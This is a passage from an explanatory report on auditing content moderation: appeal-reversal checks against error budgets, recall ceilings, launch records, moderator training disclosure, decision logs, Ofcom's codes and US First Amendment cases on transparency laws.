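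For the same reason, passing the check does not prove that a platform's error rate is within budget. In the earlier example, a platform wrongly removes 50,000 of a million posts and reverses 6,000 of the removals. Its true error rate is 5 per cent, but its reversal rate of 0.6 per cent is well within a 3 per cent budget. Agarwal and colleagues would report that result as "no contradiction detected".

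Some platforms could not fail a test based on the share of removals reversed on appeal, even if every removal were wrong. If users can appeal against only 25,000 of a million removals, at most 2.5 per cent can be reversed. The paper calls such a result uninformative and asks platforms to publish their rule for identifying these cases in advance.

Real reversal rates may often be too low for the check to find anything. Google reversed about 247,000 decisions on YouTube content in the first half of 2025, and YouTube reported about 30 million decisions on user content in the second half. Dividing the first count by the second gives a rate of about 0.8 per cent, which would not contradict an error budget as low as 1 per cent, though the periods differ and the counts may cover different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their check would be of little use if reversal rates were far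 below error budgets everywhere. Their paper is theoretical and tests no real data, although all three work for Meta.

### How a platform could game the check

The platform controls most of the inputs, and the easiest way for it to pass would be to refuse more appeals. If it refused 20,000 of the 47,000 appeals that succeeded, its reversal rate would fall to 2.7 per cent and it would pass, but 20,000 more wrongful removals would stay in place. A fall in reversals therefore needs an explanation before anyone treats it as an improvement.

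A platform could also hide a badly enforced rule inside a large total. According to a leaked Facebook document cited by Kayyali, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time. If 77 per cent of one group of removals were wrong, but that group made up only 1 per cent of all removals, those errors would add less than 0.8 percentage points to the platform's overall error rate. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want a separate check for each "slice", meaning one rule in one market and language, on one part of the product, over a fixed period. They also want someone outside the company to fix the settings in advance.

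Even under outside control, appeal reviewers who misread a rule in the same way as the classifier will uphold its mistakes, so the check will not reveal them. Outside control also gives less protection to groups who seldom appeal.

### A ceiling on recall

Reports from users can expose missed violations in a similar way. When a user reports a post that the platform had left up, and the platform then removes it under the same rule and on the same evidence, it has admitted a miss. Let T be the number of correct removals, C the number of these confirmed misses, and δ the share of them that were not real misses. Then:

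recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ) × C)

Nobody knows exactly how many removals were correct (T), but T cannot exceed the total number of removals. With one million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7 per cent. If the platform also reversed 47,000 removals as mistakes, T is at most 953,000 and the ceiling falls to 87.2 per cent. In both cases, a platform that promised 95 per cent recall has missed its target. Using the 87.7 per cent ceiling, that conclusion would fail only if more than about 62 per cent of the confirmed misses were not actually violations. True recall is probably well below the ceiling, because users do not report every violation.

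The total must include every removal of rule-breaking content in the slice, however the platform made it. If the platform left out another two million posts that a separate team had correctly removed while closing accounts, the correct ceiling would be 3,000,000 / 3,140,000, or about 95.5 per cent, and the platform might have met its target.

### What makes a report checkable

Agarwal and colleagues list eight things that a published account needs for each slice:

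1. the definition of the slice, with confirmation that the reversals belong to the removals it covers
2. the number of decisions, and how many of them users could appeal against
3. the number of reversals and of confirmed misses
4. the error budget, the date the platform set it, a statement that it did so independently of the reversals, and whether the budget applies to this period or is a long-run aim
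5. the source of each accuracy figure, which may be a sample, complaint records or an unsupported statement
6. the values of ε and δ, whether the platform measured or assumed them, and their break-even values if it missed a target
7. the rule for calling a check uninformative, and how this slice fares under it
8. the result, which is "finding", "no finding" or "uninformative".

The fourth item is the main addition to what the DSA template already requires. Agarwal and colleagues say platforms already calculate everything on the list. They may underestimate the work of matching every reversal to its original removal, since YouTube's report and the EU database differed by a factor of about 176 on what should have been the same decisions.

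The list is a test of whether a platform kept its promise, not of whether the threshold was a good choice. To judge the threshold, a regulator needs to know what would have happened at a slightly different one. In the earlier example of a million posts, lowering the threshold would have caught 1,500 more violations and added 1,791 wrongful removals. From such figures and the platform's choice, the regulator can roughly infer how the platform weighed missed violations against wrongful removals.

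This comparison requires few labels because violations are common among posts that score between the two thresholds. In the example, about 46 per cent of those posts broke the rule, so labelling roughly 460 of them would be enough to estimate that share to within a tenth of its value. Estimating how many violations there are among all the posts left up can take 96,000 labels or more.

### Publishing how a feed is tuned

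X's August 2026 release showed that a large platform can publish its ranking weights. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights which changes a company considered and rejected. For example, someone reading Facebook's weights in 2020 would not have learned that a wider safety change could not launch if it caused "a material tradeoff" with the company's engagement metric.

A public launch record would show this. For each test of a safety change, it would state:

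- what the company changed, for how many users and for how long
- the effect on the target metric, on each guardrail metric and on views of harmful posts, with margins of error
- the guardrail limits, and whether the change launched.

Suppose a demotion reduces views of hate speech by 30 per cent and time spent by 0.7 per cent, but managers reject it because the guardrail allows a loss of only 0.5 per cent of time spent. The published weights stay the same, so outsiders can't learn about the decision from them. The launch record would show that the company gave up the reduction in hate speech views to avoid the loss of time spent.

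The record has to include failures. If a company tests 20 useless changes, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look like a success. A company that published only its successes could present that false success as evidence of its commitment to safety.

Large platforms run too many tests for anyone to read about them all, so they could limit the record to tests of safety changes and tests in which measured harm went up. Creators could also exploit published weights, for example by asking their followers to copy a link if that counts for a lot. Goals and guardrail limits are much less useful to them. A rival might learn from detailed test results, so it would make sense to give those to regulators and vetted researchers and publish only a summary.

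### Publishing how moderators learn the rules

Quality targets are the easiest part of moderator training to disclose. A platform that requires 94 per cent agreement with its answer key and an average of 55 seconds per item could publish both numbers today. It could also publish most of its internal guidelines, leaving out lists of coded terms and other signals that would help people evade moderation. Current test cases have to stay private so that moderators can't memorise the answers, but publishing old ones would show how the company wants moderators to decide awkward cases.

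When a language model moderates content, the equivalent records are the policy text in its prompt, the model's name and version, and its results on the test cases.

None of these documents can prove that moderators follow their training. Outsiders could check by relabelling a random sample of posts without seeing the moderators' decisions. Ideally, one panel would use only the published rule and another would use the internal guidelines.

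Suppose the sample includes 100 posts like the neighbour's screenshot, which repeat an insult to complain about it, and moderators removed 78 of them.

| Removed by the panel with the published rule | Removed by the panel with the internal guidelines | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | The guidelines are stricter than the rule users can read |
| 10 | 12 | Moderators depart from the guidelines, perhaps because of their training sessions or scoring |
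| 75 | 80 | The published rule itself covers these posts |

If three labellers each reviewed a sample of 1,000 posts at 55 seconds per post, they would need about 46 hours in total. Training them would take longer. Meta gives its reviewers at least 80 hours of training, which would be at least 240 hours for three people. The labellers would also see private and disturbing material, so auditors or vetted researchers should do this work in a secure setting. EFF recommends regular audits of automated systems, with particular attention to conflict zones and languages with little training data, and says companies should audit their outside vendors too.

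### A dated log of decisions

Error rates and guidelines do not show who made a choice or what else they considered. A platform could record this in a log, with one entry for each important change to a threshold, feed or training course. An invented entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Change | Raise the threshold for automatic removal of hate speech |
| Responsible role | Head of integrity |
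| Evidence | Labels for 460 posts between the old and new thresholds |
| Expected effect per million posts | 1,791 fewer wrongful removals, 1,500 more missed violations |
| Alternative rejected | Send the affected posts to moderators |
| Reason for rejecting it | Too few moderators |
| Next review | 3 September 2026 |

The public needs to know the decision-maker's role but not their name, because publishing names could expose employees to harassment. Regulators could have both. To guard against later rewriting, the company could send each entry to the regulator on the day of the decision. Alternatively, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the entry, a short string that would no longer match the text if anyone changed a word. It could then release the text months later, when the old threshold would be less useful to people trying to evade it.

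Employees who expect outsiders to read the log may enter "we balanced safety and expression" and have the real argument in a meeting. Even a private Meta document recorded that the leadership had changed its mind about verifying advertisers but did not give the reason. The dates, settings and predicted effects would probably be the most reliable parts of a log, because later measurements or leaked documents could contradict them.

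### How close Ofcom's codes come

The UK has already adopted parts of this. Ofcom's codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation provisions in Ofcom illegal content Codes of Practice*. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (June 2026) is a consolidated draft that includes amendments not in force when Ofcom published it. A company that follows the recommended measures counts as complying with the related legal duties. It may use other measures instead, but must keep a record of how they meet those duties.

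Large services, and smaller ones with several kinds of risk, should set and record targets for how quickly and accurately they moderate, then measure their performance against those targets. They should also train moderators to apply internal policies, and provide more training when moderators misunderstand a particular kind of harm. Both recommendations predate Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026).

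The UK recommendation is that companies record an accuracy target in advance, which is close to an error budget, but it does not call for publishing the target. Companies should also record their internal content policies, which explicitly "need not" be public. The EU requires companies to publish results but not to set targets, and the reversal check depends on both targets and publication.

Under the codes, every service should also name a person who has to explain and justify decisions about illegal content to its most senior governing body. Large or multi-risk services should write down the responsibilities of each senior manager involved in managing those risks.

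The nearest thing to a decision log applies to hash matching for child sexual abuse images. Under the draft, a company should keep a written record of how it balanced precision against recall and what information it considered, and should review the balance at least every six months. It should also record how many matches people reviewed and how many were false alarms. The draft has no such requirement for hate speech classifiers.

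Ofcom recommends that services with a medium or high risk of at least two specified kinds of illegal harm collect safety metrics when they test recommender systems on their users. A company that does this will already have some of the figures a launch record needs. But the codes deal with illegal content, and most moderation enforces a platform's own rules.

### Low targets, paperwork and political pressure

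A company that expects criticism for missing a 3 per cent budget may declare 10 per cent instead. Agarwal and colleagues would require it to publish the target that its staff work towards, and to give a reason for any change. An auditor with access to internal documents could check whether staff do work towards the published target, but the public could not. A lax budget would at least embarrass the company, which would have to announce that it tolerates one wrongful removal in every ten.

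A platform with 20 rules and 24 languages would need 480 budgets, and more if they were also divided by country or type of post. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring budgets only where there are enough decisions to make the check informative, and publishing the share of slices that have a budget. This would leave out many of the small languages in which moderation tends to be weakest. The recall ceiling can help in those languages, because each confirmed miss lowers it, even if few people send reports.

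Governments could also use the figures to put pressure on platforms. A company that considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad would set its threshold at 0.5. If officials then threaten fines that make each missed violation four times as costly as a wrongful removal, the cost rule lowers the threshold to 0.2. EFF urges lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression. Letting companies set their own targets, and requiring figures for both kinds of mistake, would reduce this danger but not remove it, because officials could still criticise a company over whichever number they disliked.

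### Free speech limits in the United States

US companies can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and harassment. X sued in 2023. A district judge refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in September 2024.

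The two courts applied different tests. The district judge used the relaxed test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, which covers factual and uncontroversial disclosures by businesses. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote for the appeals court that the reports on categories of content were not commercial speech and that the law singled out particular subjects. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, which is much harder for a law to pass, and found that the provisions would probably fail because they were not narrowly tailored to the goal of transparency.

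California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions, according to Tech Policy Press' *X v. Bonta* (2025). One of them would have required companies to report how many posts they removed in each category, how often users appealed and how often the company reversed itself. The reversal check needs these kinds of counts.

Companies must still describe how their automated systems enforce the rules and when a person reviews the decision. Smith had left open whether that duty is constitutional. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he believes it is unconstitutional and doubts that it would help anyone, because compliance teams will give vague answers to avoid being caught out. That is a good reason to ask for numbers, which are harder to make vague than descriptions.

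New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act covers much the same subjects as California's original law, but has so far survived. X challenged it too, and Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on 26 August 2026, according to *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech* (Stempel, 2026). Cronan held that the law required "purely factual and uncontroversial information" and compared this requirement to making restaurants disclose calories. X cannot amend its complaint, but the decision did not rule out an appeal. Companies that break the law face fines of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

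The first reports were due by 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act* (2025). Maynard's *New York Social Media Terms-of-Service Reports* catalogues 29 filings for the second half of 2025, including those from Meta, YouTube, TikTok, X, Snap and LinkedIn.

A separate New York law on hateful conduct has also fared better than California's. In *Volokh v. James*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, said in 2025 that the law would pass the relaxed test if read one way, and asked the state's highest court how to read it. That court chose a narrow reading in 2026 that will probably save the law, according to *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct* (Mann and Polster, 2026).

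A US law on error budgets would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it required companies to report figures under their own rules and did not list controversial categories. That would weaken one of the Ninth Circuit's grounds for strict scrutiny. A mandatory public decision log would be harder to defend because companies would have to explain their editorial reasoning, and a court might treat those explanations as opinions rather than facts.
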